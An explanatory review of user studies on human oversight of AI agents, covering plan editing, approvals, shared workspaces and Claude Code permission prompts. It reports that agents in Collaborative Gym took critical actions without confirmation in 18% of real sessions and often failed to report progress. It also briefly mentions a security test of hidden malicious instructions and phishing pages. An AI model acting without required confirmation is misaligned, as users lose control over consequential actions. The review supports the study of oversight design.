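The researchers picked these tasks because the results need checking and the agents were likely to ask for approval or run into problems. Participants thought aloud as they worked, then filled in questionnaires and were interviewed. Because they all used the same interface with the same controls, the study can show how people reacted to the controls, but not whether the controls improved the results.

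Magentic-UI scored 74.58 out of 100 on the System Usability Scale, a standard ten-item questionnaire on which 68 is commonly treated as average. Nine of the 12 participants agreed that the system was easy to use, and 11 did not find it unnecessarily complex.

However, only five of the 12 participants (41.7%) agreed that they would like to use Magentic-UI frequently. This figure is very rough because the sample is so small, and its 95% confidence interval runs from about 15% to 72%. Mozannar and colleagues suggest that people may not need much help with web tasks, or that this kind of interface may not suit the tasks they do often.

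Speed may also be part of the explanation. Delays were the main complaint, raised by eight participants. In the researchers' automated test on live websites, the median successful task took just under two minutes and the median failed task almost four. Nine participants expected to use such a system mainly to gather information for their own decisions, a narrower job than acting on their behalf.

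### Editing plans and taking over the browser

Mozannar and colleagues list which participants did or said each thing. Someone missing from a list may not have brought the subject up, so the true counts may be higher.

Seven participants edited the plan before the agents started, usually to add a personal preference. Several found this easy, and one said it was easier than writing a plan from scratch. Four thought the agents followed their plans faithfully, but three were disappointed that the agents ignored their changes. One of the three complained that the agent "had a set idea of what it wanted to do".

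Even more people, ten, changed the plan while the agents were working, with mixed success. The researchers attribute these changes to how hard it is to anticipate every criterion in advance. In the shuttle example, the employee may not have an opinion about the nine o'clock departure until the eight o'clock turns out to be full. This weakens one hoped-for benefit of co-planning, that people can pay less attention after agreeing on the steps. A newcomer's acceptance of a plan may also mean little. One participant said they were lenient about plans because they didn't yet know exactly how the system worked.

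Participants took over the browser for several reasons. Eight did so because of delays or other frustrating behaviour, and seven because they thought the agent had made a mistake. For example, it chose Monday prices when a participant wanted a weekend day, and it looked for hotels on a blog instead of a booking site. A better model would remove many of these reasons.

It wouldn't remove every takeover, because people also took over to make a choice themselves or to look at something they were curious about. Users disagreed about sharing sensitive information with the agent. Two wanted the convenience of a system that knew their passwords, two wanted to keep full control, and one was unsure about giving it even a zip code.

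Two participants met CAPTCHAs that kept failing even after they took over from the agent, although co-tasking is supposed to let a person get past one in seconds. Four participants wanted to change a step the agent had already completed and rerun the task from there, which would have been especially useful for mistakes that happened while they were looking at another task.

### Fewer approvals, more questions

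The most common complaint about approvals, made by six participants, was having to approve adding an item to the shopping cart, which they considered low-risk. Their view fits the rule that asking is worthwhile only when *e* × *h* is greater than *c*, because removing a pizza from a cart takes seconds and the harm *h* is therefore tiny. Three participants also found it excessive to have to approve a new plan right after asking for the change themselves.

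Participants did want to be asked before riskier actions. Four mentioned payments, one sending e-mails and another signing up for subscriptions. Two thought the number of approvals was about right, and two preferred more than strictly necessary so that the agent wouldn't make an important decision without them. The action guard's judge has instructions to request approval when in doubt, which suits the two who wanted more approvals better than the six who complained about the cart. Microsoft Research later recalibrated critical points, moving closer to what the six wanted.

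Although some participants disliked some of the approvals, five wanted the agent to ask more clarifying questions when a task left details unspecified. One of them wanted it to ask about their budget and whether they were vegan when recommending restaurants. Two preferred to get several questions at once rather than spread out.

People answering an approval request check a choice the agent has already made, but a clarifying question lets them give the agent information it lacks. Counting interruptions misses this difference. An interface could interrupt people just as often but annoy them less if it replaced approval requests about the cart with questions about what they wanted.

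Four participants wanted a third option besides approving and rejecting an action. Mozannar and colleagues connect this with the wish to change plans while the work is under way. Users can stop an action by rejecting it, but the rejection doesn't include what they would have preferred. Someone who wants a larger pizza can reject the click and explain the problem in the chat, or approve it and fix the order afterwards. If the approval request accepted corrections, they could reject the click and explain the problem in one step.

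These preferences differ too much for one setting to suit everyone. Mozannar and colleagues suggest that an agent could learn when to interrupt, since users may want fewer approval requests as they come to trust it. But trust can grow even if the agent hasn't become more reliable, so the agent would also need evidence that asking less often was safe.

### Leaving the agent to work

Five participants said they would want to use Magentic-UI to run tasks in the background. One, who was otherwise uneasy about letting an agent act for them, said that watching it all the time "defeats the whole purpose". Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues attribute the wish to multitask largely to the delays, so a faster agent might reduce it.

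Five participants thought the red marker clearly showed which tasks needed their attention, though one of them and one other participant found its design confusing. When returning to a task, four participants could easily tell where it stood, helped by the summaries, while two struggled. Two participants suggested an overview of the state of every task.

Three participants felt more comfortable leaving the agents alone because of the controls. One was confident about doing something else while the agents worked because "it looks like a lot of safeguards have been implemented". In a separate security test with 24 scenarios, such as phishing pages and hidden malicious instructions, no attack succeeded with the default settings, but some did when the researchers switched the protections off.

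Those safeguards are meant to prevent harmful actions and don't check whether an answer is correct. The participant who felt reassured by them also noticed that the agent was taking aquarium prices from an unofficial website, but decided to trust it anyway. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues report that participants missed small errors with large effects, but their paper draws on the same sessions, so the two papers are not independent evidence.

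## Editing the plan before the agent starts: an experiment with 248 people

*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) tested whether editing an agent's plan improves the results. The Magentic-UI study could not show this because it had no comparison group. Some participants in *Plan-Then-Execute* could edit the plan before the agent started work, while others got the same plan but could not change it. The researchers varied control over the execution in the same way, which made four groups of 60 to 64 people.

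### Six errands in a simulated world

Each participant worked through the same six tasks in random order: exchange currency, repay a credit card, book a television repair, set alarms, book flights, and plan a trip to Japan. The agent ran on GPT-3.5-turbo, an OpenAI model that was already old when the study came out. Software simulated the bank and the airline, so no real money moved.

For each task, the agent wrote a plan with numbered main steps and sub-steps. It then turned each main step into exactly one action, such as booking a particular flight. If a main step contained two actions, the agent might leave one out. A tutorial explained this to the participants.

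People in the two planning groups could rewrite, add or delete steps, or split one step into two. People with control over execution saw each action before the agent carried it out. They could approve it, tell the agent what to change, or choose another action and fill in the details by hand. They could also ask the agent to repeat a step if they disliked the result. Nobody could go back to the plan once execution had begun.

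He and colleagues asked participants a yes-or-no question after each stage about whether they trusted the plan, or the execution, to give a correct outcome. They scored every plan from 1 to 5 and counted only a 5 as good. They counted trust in a plan as calibrated if the participant trusted a good plan or distrusted a flawed one. They judged trust in the execution in the same way, by whether the agent had done the task correctly. A questionnaire at the end measured general trust in the assistant.

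### Gains on one task, losses on another

This is how often the agent completed each task correctly:

| Task | Original plan | No control | Execution only | Planning only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange currency | Flawed | 0% | 0% | 10% | 13% |
| Repay credit card | Flawed | 78% | 72% | 66% | 75% |
| Book TV repair | Flawed | 44% | 42% | 36% | 52% |
| Set alarms | Good | 95% | 89% | 75% | 82% |
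| Book flights | Good | 98% | 91% | 92% | 90% |
| Plan trip to Japan | Good | 6% | 23% | 3% | 22% |
| Average | | 54% | 53% | 47% | 56% |

Across the pooled groups, the success rate was about 51% with plan editing and 53% without it. The 95% confidence interval for the difference is roughly −6 to +3 percentage points, so a large average benefit is unlikely. The success rate was about 54% with control over the execution and 50% without it, and the interval for that difference is roughly −1 to +8 points. He and colleagues found neither overall effect statistically significant.

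The effects on some individual tasks were larger than the averages. Plan editing raised success on the currency task from zero to 12%, but lowered it on the alarm task from 92% to 79%. Control over the execution had its largest effect on the trip task, where success rose from 5% to 23%. The plan for the trip was good, but the agent tended to pick an itinerary that didn't match the request, and only someone checking its actions could correct that.

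Editing also lowered the average quality of the plans, from 3.8 to between 3.6 and 3.7. Quality rose significantly only on the currency task. It fell on the television repair task and on all three tasks that started with a perfect plan. A perfect score can only go down, so the experiment's design explains some of that fall. But on the alarm task the results got worse along with the plan, so some edits did harm.

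The editor may have contributed. Participants deleted steps 394 times, more than all additions and splits combined, and deleting a step also removed its sub-steps. Some found the plans far too detailed, and some asked for an undo function, which the editor lacked. The alarm plan had one step to cancel Thursday's morning alarm and another to set a new one for the evening. Anyone who deleted the cancellation step as clutter would have ended up with both alarms.

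Editing plans also increased mental demand, time pressure and frustration, and people who edited plans were less confident in them. General trust in the assistant hardly differed between the groups.

### A plan that looked right

In the currency task, the user wants to buy 10,000 euros with US dollars and then sell 5,000 US dollars for euros. The agent's plan has two main steps:

1. Log in to the user's account.
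2. Conduct the foreign exchange transactions. The sub-steps describe buying the euros, then selling the dollars.

The plan covers everything in the request, and its sub-steps give the right currencies and amounts. But because the agent performs one action per main step, it buys the euros and never sells the dollars. To fix this, the user has to split step 2 in two. Of the people who couldn't edit the plan, 84% trusted it. More than half still trusted the execution afterwards, although the second transaction had never happened. Control over the execution didn't help, because it didn't let users add the missing step.

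People were similarly willing to trust the plans in the other tasks. According to the calibration figures, people in the two groups that couldn't edit trusted both the three good plans and the three flawed plans about 87% of the time, so their trust barely depended on whether a plan was good.

In all four groups, trust in the plans was calibrated about half the time. Trusting every plan would give the same score, since half the plans were good. He et al. report a strong correlation (0.72) between plan quality and calibrated trust, and conclude that people calibrate their trust better when the plan is good. A simpler explanation is that people who almost always say they trust the plan are right whenever it is good. The correlation between plan quality and trust itself was only 0.06.

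However, a low calibration score didn't always mean that people were wrong about the outcome. The plan for repaying the credit card was missing a step, so trusting it counted as an error, yet the agent completed the task 78% of the time without help. Trusting the plan for the trip counted as correct, although the agent nearly always failed when left alone. The scores measure whether people recognised a flawless plan, which is a different skill from predicting whether the agent will succeed.

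The currency example also depends on this agent's unusual rule of taking only one action per step. The plan accurately describes what the user wants, but the agent loses the second transaction when it converts the steps into actions. Magentic-UI's agents can take several actions per step, so they wouldn't lose it for that reason. A user reviewing a plan has to understand both the plan and how the agent will carry it out.

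### Ambiguity and the user's own knowledge

Mozannar and colleagues expected co-planning to resolve ambiguity, add the user's knowledge, draw on human planning ability and make oversight easier. The six tasks can provide little evidence on the first two benefits, because the requests spelled out nearly everything that mattered and the participants were acting for an imaginary person whose preferences they knew only from the text.

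Later work on clarifying questions comes closer. Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Is That Clear?*, gave 180 people everyday decisions such as choosing earbuds or an apartment. An AI assistant asked half of them two questions about their preferences before recommending anything. These people felt better understood and were more satisfied. They also asked for a change to suit their preferences after 11% of the answers, compared with 19% in the other group. The questions had evidently given the assistant knowledge it would otherwise have lacked.

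*Plans Work in Mysterious Ways* (Kumar, Dutta and colleagues, 2026) tested questions and an editable plan together. Twenty-four people built spreadsheets with two versions of an agent, one that started work at once and one that first asked questions and proposed a plan of up to seven short steps. With the second version, participants refined the results less afterwards and liked the tool better, which supports the idea that effort at the start can replace effort later. But the finished workbooks were much the same with both versions, even though the agent ran on Claude Sonnet 4.5, a far stronger model than GPT-3.5-turbo.

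Asking more questions doesn't reliably improve results either. In *PersonaCUABench* (2026), a benchmark in which computer-use agents serve users with different personas, researchers required OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to ask at least one clarifying question per task. Across 370 comparisons, its average completion score went from 0.48 to 0.46, with no clear change in any task category, while the number of steps rose by about a third. The scoring may miss some of the value of asking. In one case, the agent paused for a price check the user had requested, and the automatic checker gave it no credit because the job was unfinished.

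Which questions an agent asks seems to matter more than how many it asks. *Asking What Matters* (2026) reports that coding agents' performance often levelled off or fell as they asked a simulated user more questions. A model trained to ask relevant questions that the user could answer matched GPT-5 with an average of 3.0 questions per task, compared with GPT-5's 5.1.

### Are people better planners than the agent?

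The results of the experiment by He and colleagues count against the claim about human planning ability, since participants fixed few of the flawed plans and damaged some of the good ones. But Mozannar and colleagues made the narrower claim that users *might* plan better than the agent in certain fields. The experiment is a weak test of that claim because its participants were recruited online to handle a stranger's banking.

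Expertise does help with some errors. In *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work*, Ma, Koedinger and colleagues (2026) studied 20 professionals with widely varying experience in data science. In one part of the study, the participants worked without AI to correct a flawed analysis plan and review a flawed report. More than half caught most of the errors visible in the text. For example, 70% objected to an analysis of a tool's use that left out people who hadn't adopted it. Almost nobody caught errors that required checking a claim against the evidence.

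This suggests that reviewing a plan works best when the flaw is in the approach. A reader can spot a missing comparison group in the plan, but can't tell whether the data will be usable until there are results to check.

Better editing tools don't obviously solve the problem. In *How to Steer Your Multi-Agent System* by He, Kim and colleagues (2026), 13 people from a research lab repaired plans drawn as diagrams. One version of the interface offered only basic edits and comments on the whole plan. The other also let participants merge and split steps with AI help or have the agent rewrite a selected part. The extra tools reduced the effort of restructuring a plan, but participants produced slightly better plans with the basic version. As they tired, they stopped checking intermediate results and began to accept whatever looked plausible.

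*SHRIMP* (2026) found similar results for robot plans. It compared people who saw no plan, people who saw one, and people who could also edit it. Compared with having no plan, being able to edit one increased users' sense of autonomy and made the system seem more transparent. Just seeing the plan had no significant effect on either. But editing was more work than just looking, and the robots' success rates didn't differ significantly.

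### Does an agreed plan need less watching?

Users can safely watch an agent less closely after agreeing on a plan only if a good plan leads to good work. In the experiment by He and colleagues, about a third of the runs that started from a perfect plan still gave the wrong result. Nearly half of those failures came from a wrong detail in an action, such as the wrong itinerary, and most of the rest came from actions the agent couldn't complete. Newer models make fewer such mistakes, but users can't foresee them from the plan.

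There is also evidence that helping to specify a task makes people check the result less. In the study by Zheng and colleagues, two of the three answers each person saw broke a stated requirement. After clarifying questions, people averaged 55 seconds reading an answer, compared with 81 seconds without them. They accepted 52% of the flawed answers unchanged, up from 39%, and 76% of the correct ones, up from 61%. They were more willing to accept answers in general, but hardly any better at telling good ones from bad.

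People accepted 60% of the flawed answers when the assistant had asked about the part of the decision related to the error, compared with 43% when it had asked about something else. For example, someone who had chosen to install a smart lock themselves might be recommended one that respected this choice but would arrive a week after the deadline. Zheng and colleagues suggest that people treat a topic as settled once the assistant has asked about it. The experiment can't separate this from the effect of people seeing their own preference in the answer.

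An interface can counteract some of this. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026), 214 people reviewed AI plans for writing tasks, along with the drafts based on them. Three of the five plans contained a planted error, such as a missing step. Before giving their final judgment, some participants had to pick a step and state the assumptions behind it. Others had to consider what would happen if a key step failed or changed, and a third group did both exercises. A control group only pressed a button to proceed.

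Identifying assumptions reduced overreliance the most and didn't make the task more demanding. But participants considered the what-if question more helpful, another case in which people's preferences didn't match what improved their judgment. For the currency plan, it might be useful to ask the user how many transactions the agent will carry out in step 2. This is more specific than asking whether the plan looks right, and the user has to think about the execution to answer it.

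### What would change outside the experiment

Simulated tasks remove most of the reasons to be careful. He and colleagues paid a bonus of five pence for each good plan and each correct result, while a real currency order could cost the user thousands of euros. People working on their own projects may be more critical. Users of the coding agent Claude Code, for example, reject 39% of its plans. But people also get tired and rushed at work, so higher stakes don't guarantee closer reading.

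All three riskier tasks came with flawed plans and all three less risky ones with good plans, so the experiment can't separate the effect of risk from that of plan quality. Every task also had a known correct answer, as in GAIA, which leaves out cases where two users would rightly want different plans. The researchers excluded four people who had each produced more than three low-quality plans, which can only have made plan editing look better.

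Better models change how much users improve a plan by editing it, and the experiment can't measure this change. If most plans are already good, users have fewer errors to fix and more chances to introduce new ones. The remaining errors may also be harder to see, because a stronger model is likely to write a more convincing plan.

Some of the failures could also come from people having to finish the plan before they saw any of the work. One participant "mostly left the default plans (they looked fine)", then found that a couple needed changing, and would have preferred to alternate between planning and testing. The research system Cocoa lets people revise the plan while the agent works through it.

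## Sharing the work in Cocoa, CowPilot and Collaborative Gym

Three research platforms let a person and an agent keep dividing a job between them as the work proceeds. In Cocoa they share a list of steps, in CowPilot a web browser, and in Collaborative Gym a workspace where either can act at any moment. The first versions date from December 2024 and January 2025, and the main experiments used GPT-4o, so the scores are out of date. The comparisons are still more useful, because they test shared work against chatting with the same agent, leaving the agent to work alone, and doing the job without it.

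### Assigning steps in Cocoa

In *Cocoa*, Feng, Pu and colleagues (2024) describe a document editor for researchers with a built-in agent that can search and summarise millions of scientific papers. They first interviewed nine doctoral students, who wanted help finding literature but preferred to do the higher-level reasoning themselves.

In Cocoa, a researcher highlights a question in their project notes, and the agent proposes several plans. The plan they pick appears in the document as an editable list of steps, each with a switch that assigns it to the agent or the researcher. The researcher might give the agent a broad search and choose the key papers themselves. Cocoa pauses when it reaches a step assigned to the researcher.

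Cocoa's design borrows from computational notebooks, in which data scientists write a program in small pieces and check the output of each before running the next. Users can run the whole plan at once or go step by step. After a step, they can delete irrelevant papers from the results, add ones the agent missed, or rewrite the step and run it again. If a rewritten step makes the later ones pointless, the agent suggests replacements. Four participants in the Magentic-UI study had wanted to return to a finished step in this way.

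Sixteen researchers tried Cocoa and an ordinary chat window, spending 25 minutes with each on open questions from their own projects. Both used the same agent and search tools, so any difference should come from the interface.

| | Chat | Cocoa |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to steer (median rating out of 5) | 3 | 4 |
| Easy to use | 4.5 | 4 |
| Useful | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Time spent inspecting output | 54.1% | 33.6% |
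| Time spent planning or asking for new work | 17.4% | 21.5% |
| Time spent editing output or doing own steps | 3.1% | 15.2% |

No participant found Cocoa harder to steer than the chat, and the difference in steering was statistically significant. Ease of use did not differ significantly, so Feng and colleagues conclude that Cocoa improves steering without sacrificing ease of use. However, a small loss could easily go undetected with only 16 participants, and they had watched a video about Cocoa and practised with it for ten minutes before they started.

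Participants spent more time inspecting output than on any other activity with both systems, but they spent about eight minutes on it with Cocoa and more than 13 with the chat. Feng and colleagues interpret this as a shift from passive reading to active steering. That is plausible, since people who prune a list of papers are also checking it. But nobody graded the finished work or planted errors in it, so the shorter inspection time could also mean that participants checked less. Participants rated the two systems equally useful.

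The comparison also can't show which feature made Cocoa easier to steer, because the chat lacked all three: the visible plan, the editable results and the assignable steps. Feng and colleagues suggest testing versions of Cocoa that each lack only one of them.

The assignable steps probably contributed little. In the lab, participants reassigned 15 of 86 steps, and most participants ended up giving everything to the agent. Some were curious about what it could do, and others felt they had too little time to do steps themselves. When seven of them used Cocoa for a week in their own research, they kept more of the work, including close reading, running experiments and formulating the main idea. One kept the final step because it involved something nobody had done before and they didn't trust the agent with it. Short lab sessions may therefore underestimate how much of the work people want to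 do themselves, although this evidence comes from only seven computer science volunteers.

### Five seconds to object

CowPilot (Huq, Wang and colleagues, 2025) is a Chrome extension that highlights the agent's next action on the page, explains the reason for it, and waits up to five seconds. If the user does nothing, the action goes ahead. If the user pauses the agent, they can click and type themselves, and a language model turns their raw mouse and keyboard events into a short list of actions. The agent receives this list when the user presses "resume", so it has a record of what changed.

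CowPilot goes ahead with an action unless the user objects. This avoids the constant approvals that annoyed Magentic-UI's participants, but a payment could go through while the user isn't watching. Magentic-UI's action guard would hold the same payment until someone responded.

Huq and colleagues tested the extension on 27 tasks from WebArena, a benchmark that runs on self-hosted websites. They ran it with GPT-4o and the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B.

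| | Success | Agent's steps | Person's steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o alone | 48% | 5.5 | – |
| GPT-4o with a person | 95% | 6.4 | 1.1 |
| Llama alone | 4% | 7.0 | – |
| Llama with a person | 81% | 4.8 | 4.2 |
| Person alone | 89% | – | 9.9 |

With GPT-4o, the person performed only 15.2% of the steps, and the pair succeeded about twice as often as the agent alone. The evidence that the pair does better than a person alone is much weaker. The pair led by six percentage points, which is fewer than two of the 27 tasks, and three of the paper's authors acted as the users. They did the same tasks in more than one mode and acknowledge that the order may have affected the results.

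The Llama results show that adding an agent can also hurt performance. The person rescued most of the tasks that Llama would have failed, but the pair still did worse than the person alone, in line with the average result of the 2024 meta-analysis.

Someone who can take over at any time should succeed about as often as they would alone, so the more interesting question is how much effort they save. The drop from 9.9 steps to 1.1 measures the saving in clicking and typing, but CowPilot's user also has to watch everything the agent does, which takes up to half a minute per task at five seconds per suggestion. Huq and colleagues list the need for constant observation as a limitation, and they don't report whether the user and agent together finished sooner than a person alone.

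### Learning when people step in

The follow-up, *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents* (Huq, Wang and colleagues, 2026), tested CowPilot with 20 outside users instead of the authors. Each user did ten set tasks and ten of their own choice, which produced 400 recordings. On average, users took 1.6 of the 8.7 steps in the set tasks and 0.9 of the 7.0 steps in their own, although the paper's total count of human actions implies a larger share, about a third.

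People stepped in to correct errors, to get past awkward parts of a page such as menus and CAPTCHAs, and to enforce their preferences. Some preferences only became clear during the task. For example, participants who asked for toothpaste might not name a brand until they saw the agent choose one. Asking questions before the task could have caught this only if one of them was about brands.

The researchers sorted the 20 users into four groups. Hands-off users almost never intervened, and hands-on users intervened often. Takeover users stepped in late and tended to finish the job themselves, while collaborative users made brief corrections earlier and returned control to the agent. The sample is too small to establish that these are stable types, but it suggests that one fixed rule for when to interrupt would suit some users badly.

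The next step was to predict interventions. Users stepped in at about one in seven test steps, so a model that never predicted an intervention would be right 85.3% of the time. The best trained model had the same accuracy, but it did identify some of the interventions, and its timing was slightly better than that of Claude 4 Sonnet, a general-purpose model from 2025.

The researchers then built such predictions into a new version called PlowPilot, which asks for help only when it predicts that the user will step in. Sixteen people rated it 36.8% higher on average than the original participants had rated CowPilot. Both versions used the same underlying agent, but 12 of the 16 had never used CowPilot and users were not randomly assigned to the two versions, so differences between the groups could explain part of the gain.

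Mozannar and colleagues had no ground truth for when an agent should interrupt. Recordings of real interventions are a partial substitute, but they show when people stepped in, which can differ from when they should have. If a user overlooks a wrong date, the recording marks that step as needing no help. A model trained on such recordings may then fail to interrupt at the kinds of errors users tend to miss.

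### Working without turns

In CowPilot, either the person or the agent is in control at any given time. *Collaborative Gym* (Shao, Samuel and colleagues, 2024) removes this restriction. Both sides can edit a shared document or run code in a shared notebook, and both can send several messages without waiting for a reply. Researchers can also add their own tasks and agents to the framework.

An agent doesn't watch the screen continuously as a person might, so the framework sends notifications. A change to the shared workspace notifies both sides, a change to a private area notifies only its owner, and a message notifies its recipient. If nothing happens for a set time, everyone is notified. The best-performing agent responds to each notification by first deciding whether to act, write to the person or wait, and then working out the details.

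Collaborative Gym has three tasks: planning a trip, writing the related-work section of a scientific paper, and analysing tables of data. In the simulated condition, GPT-4o plays the user and has information the agent lacks, such as a budget limit. Searches in this condition run on stored data, so researchers can repeat a test exactly. In the real condition, people bring their own requests and the agent uses live services such as Google Maps.

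In the simulated condition, Shao and colleagues measured how often a session produced any result and how good those results were. The table compares GPT-4o working alone with the best-performing collaborative design, also running on GPT-4o. The last column is the product of the two measures, so a missing result counts as zero.

| Task | Delivered a result | Quality if delivered (0–1) | Combined |
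|---|---|---|---|
| Travel, alone | 87.3% | 0.59 | 0.52 |
| Travel, shared | 73.5% | 0.67 | 0.49 |
| Related work, alone | 96.0% | 0.58 | 0.56 |
| Related work, shared | 97.0% | 0.66 | 0.64 |
| Data analysis, alone | 99.1% | 0.41 | 0.40 |
| Data analysis, shared | 89.1% | 0.43 | 0.39 |

Sharing the work improved the delivered results on all three tasks, but on two of them the results that were never delivered cancelled the gain. This varied by model. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the combined score rose from 0.57 to 0.64 for travel but still fell slightly for data analysis.

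*HAS-Bench* (2026), a later benchmark, also found that human participation helps most capable agents but not all agents, because an agent has to be able to use what the person contributes. The clearest gain was in safety. On 35 tasks with actions that required a person's authorisation, the share of runs without any unauthorised action rose by an average of 26.9 percentage points.

### Better results with real users

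In the real condition, 99 people took part in 150 sessions, 50 for each task. Every session produced a result, which Shao and colleagues attribute to the participants' efforts to finish the task. Participants then compared the shared result with one an autonomous agent produced from their initial request.

| Task | Preferred the shared result | Satisfaction (out of 5) | Balance of initiative |
|---|---|---|---|
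| Travel | 86% | 3.78 | 0.88 |
| Data analysis | 74% | 4.06 | 0.74 |
| Related work | 66% | 3.06 | 0.63 |

This is the strongest evidence from the three platforms that shared work beats full autonomy, since even the 95% confidence interval for related work, 53% to 79%, lies above one half. The comparison is limited, though, because the autonomous agent saw only the first request and so never learned the preferences that came up later. The judges had also helped to make one of the two results, which may have led them to favour it. Nobody did the tasks without an agent, so the win rates don't show whether the person and agent together did better than the person would have done alone.

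The last column measures how evenly the two sides took the initiative, for instance by proposing a next step. If *p* is the person's share of such messages and *q* the agent's, the balance is

−*p* log₂ *p* − *q* log₂ *q*.

The balance is 1 when both sides take equal initiative and 0 when one side takes all of it. If the person sends three of the four messages that show initiative, the balance is 0.81.

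People were most satisfied with data analysis, even though the work was unevenly split. The agent wrote and ran most of the code, while they mainly contributed new questions. They were least satisfied with related work, where many had firm views on how to organise the papers and had to instruct the agent step by step. Expertise may make collaboration more tedious even as it makes a person's contribution more valuable.

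### What goes wrong between person and agent

Three of the authors read through all 150 real sessions and found communication failures in 65% of them. They also found failures of situational awareness in 40%, such as the agent repeating a question the user had already answered. The communication failures were of seven kinds:

| What the agent failed to do | Real sessions |
|---|---|
| Report progress or announce that it had finished | 33% |
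| Confirm or explain an action beforehand | 29% |
| Tell the user that it was working on something | 23% |
| Estimate how long the work would take | 15% |
| Summarise adequately what it had done | 14% |
| Act on an implicit cue from the user | 12% |
| Ask when a request was unclear | 11% |

Most of these are failures to keep the user informed. An interface can prevent some of them regardless of the model, and Shao and colleagues note that showing the agent's actions as they happen would help when it works silently. Whether the agent asks about an unclear request depends more on the model's judgment. The 65% is the share of sessions with at least one failure, and doesn't measure how much damage the failures did. Most users still preferred the shared result.

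A more serious problem was that the agent took critical actions without confirmation in 18% of the real sessions. An agent that can send a message at any time evidently won't always send one when it matters, which is a reason to build a separate check, such as an action guard, into the program.

Shao and colleagues also tested whether working without turns was better. Professional travel planners and data analysts, 20 of each, used a version with enforced turns and then the normal version without them. In both groups, 70% preferred the normal version. Average satisfaction rose from 3.55 to 3.95 for travel and from 3.55 to 4.25 for data analysis, while ratings of the results hardly changed. But everyone used the version with turns first, so they had more practice when they used the normal one. A preference of 14 to 6 is also weak evidence by itself, since a split at least that uneven would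 occur by chance about 12% of the time.

### Three different yardsticks

The platforms' results are hard to combine because each study measured a different part of the bargain between person and agent.

| | Cocoa | CowPilot (2025) | Collaborative Gym (real users) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alternative to shared work | Chat with the same agent | Agent alone, person alone | Agent alone |
| Users | 16 researchers | Three of its authors | 99 people |
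| Measure of the result | Users' ratings of usefulness | Task success | Users' ratings and preferences |
| Measure of effort | Time per activity | Number of steps | None directly |

An experiment on whether sharing a task is worthwhile would need to measure the quality of the result and the person's time when the agent works alone, when the person works alone, and when they work together. CowPilot covers all three cases but doesn't measure the person's time. Cocoa measures time but has no case where the agent or the person works alone. Collaborative Gym has the most users, but its satisfaction scores can't replace a measure of effort.

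The *AgentDS Technical Report* (2026) comes closer to answering the question about quality. It concludes from a data-science competition that people and AI together outperformed either alone. In the strongest entries, people proposed approaches and judged the results, while the AI quickly carried out the ideas. But a competition doesn't assign people to methods at random, so the teams that collaborated best may have been the most skilled to begin with.

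All three platforms also keep the work inside one workspace that the agent can observe, but professionals often work outside such a space. *Kolab* (Hayati, Setiani and colleagues, 2026) recorded 115 hours of screen activity as 50 professionals from 40 occupations used agents, mainly Claude, on problems from their own jobs. One architect asked for a floor plan, then rebuilt the walls in separate design software, keeping some of the proposed layout and correcting the rest. The agent could not see these corrections.

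The professionals used 65.9% of the agents' outputs unchanged, modified 19.1% and rejected 15.0%. Those in law modified 41%, about twice the share in any other field. These figures don't measure accuracy, because people may have used incorrect outputs unchanged.

Hayati and colleagues also found that people rated the collaboration somewhat lower in sessions where they and the agent worked at the same time more often (a correlation of −0.24). This seems to conflict with the preference for working without turns in Collaborative Gym. People may like being free to act at any moment but find it tiring to do so often. Dissatisfaction could also cause the overlap, if people start doing the work themselves because the agent is slow or disappointing.

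Predicting what a person will do with an agent's work remains hard, even for newer models. Hayati and colleagues showed recordings to several models and asked them to predict whether the professional would adopt, modify or reject the output. GPT-6 Astra scored 51.3% on a measure that weights the three outcomes equally, compared with 26.5% for always guessing "adopt". It did worst on rejections, where asking the person first would have helped most.

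## Approving each action: permission prompts in Claude Code

Collaborative Gym relied on the agent to ask before critical actions, and the agent sometimes failed to. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, the program around the model prompted the user for approval by default until August 2026.

Claude Code reads and edits files and runs commands on the user's computer. When the model proposes an action, the program checks it against a set of rules. It allows reading and searching files without asking, because these actions can't change the files. For file edits and many shell commands, it shows a permission prompt with the proposed change or command. The user can allow it once, allow it and turn off similar prompts, or refuse. Unlike in CowPilot, the action doesn't run until the user answers.

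Wang, Li and Tian (2026), in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, found this kind of approval in 15 of the 21 agent products they examined in April 2026. They attribute this to the limits of the alternatives. Users can't list every permission in advance, because an agent changes its approach as it works. Fixed rules can't settle the remaining cases, since whether it is safe to delete all temporary files, for example, depends on how the project uses them. A second language model could decide instead of the user, but it would have to guess what the user meant, and an attacker who can fool the agent might fool the second model too.

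The drawback is the number of prompts. Wang and colleagues note that a single request to restructure a login module can trigger dozens. Even Magentic-UI's more selective action guard drew complaints about having to approve trivial actions.

### What a 97% approval rate means

According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans Claude Code proposes. Anthropic takes the contrast as a sign that many people approve prompts by reflex.

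The approval rate alone can't show this, because most prompts concern safe, routine commands. If one prompt in 1,000 contained a dangerous command, someone who read every prompt and refused only the dangerous ones would approve 99.9%, more than real users do. The comparison with plans can't show it either. A developer may reject a plan just to get a revised one with a different database, and a plan contains many more choices to disagree with than a command that runs the tests.

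Stronger evidence comes from how many people avoid some or all of the prompts. A quarter of interactive sessions start with permission checks switched off. By June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without a prompt, and that share was growing by about one percentage point a week.

Many of these rules are very broad. Anthropic reports that 5% of users allow any shell command and another 43% allow any command for an interpreter such as Python, which is nearly as broad because a Python script can also delete files or send data elsewhere. It isn't clear whether these are percentages of all active users or only of those with rules. About half of active command-line users have given the agent nearly unlimited permission if the percentages are of all active users, or about a quarter if they are only of those with rules. The 97% figure covers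 only the prompts that people still see.

Surveys suggest that the attention people give to permission requests varies a great deal. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, asked 107 software practitioners how they handle these requests. About 48% said they read them carefully, 34% skimmed them and 21% approved by default (respondents could choose more than one answer). A third had become less careful over time. One interviewee said that having to click something every ten seconds "kind of defeats the point of being faster".

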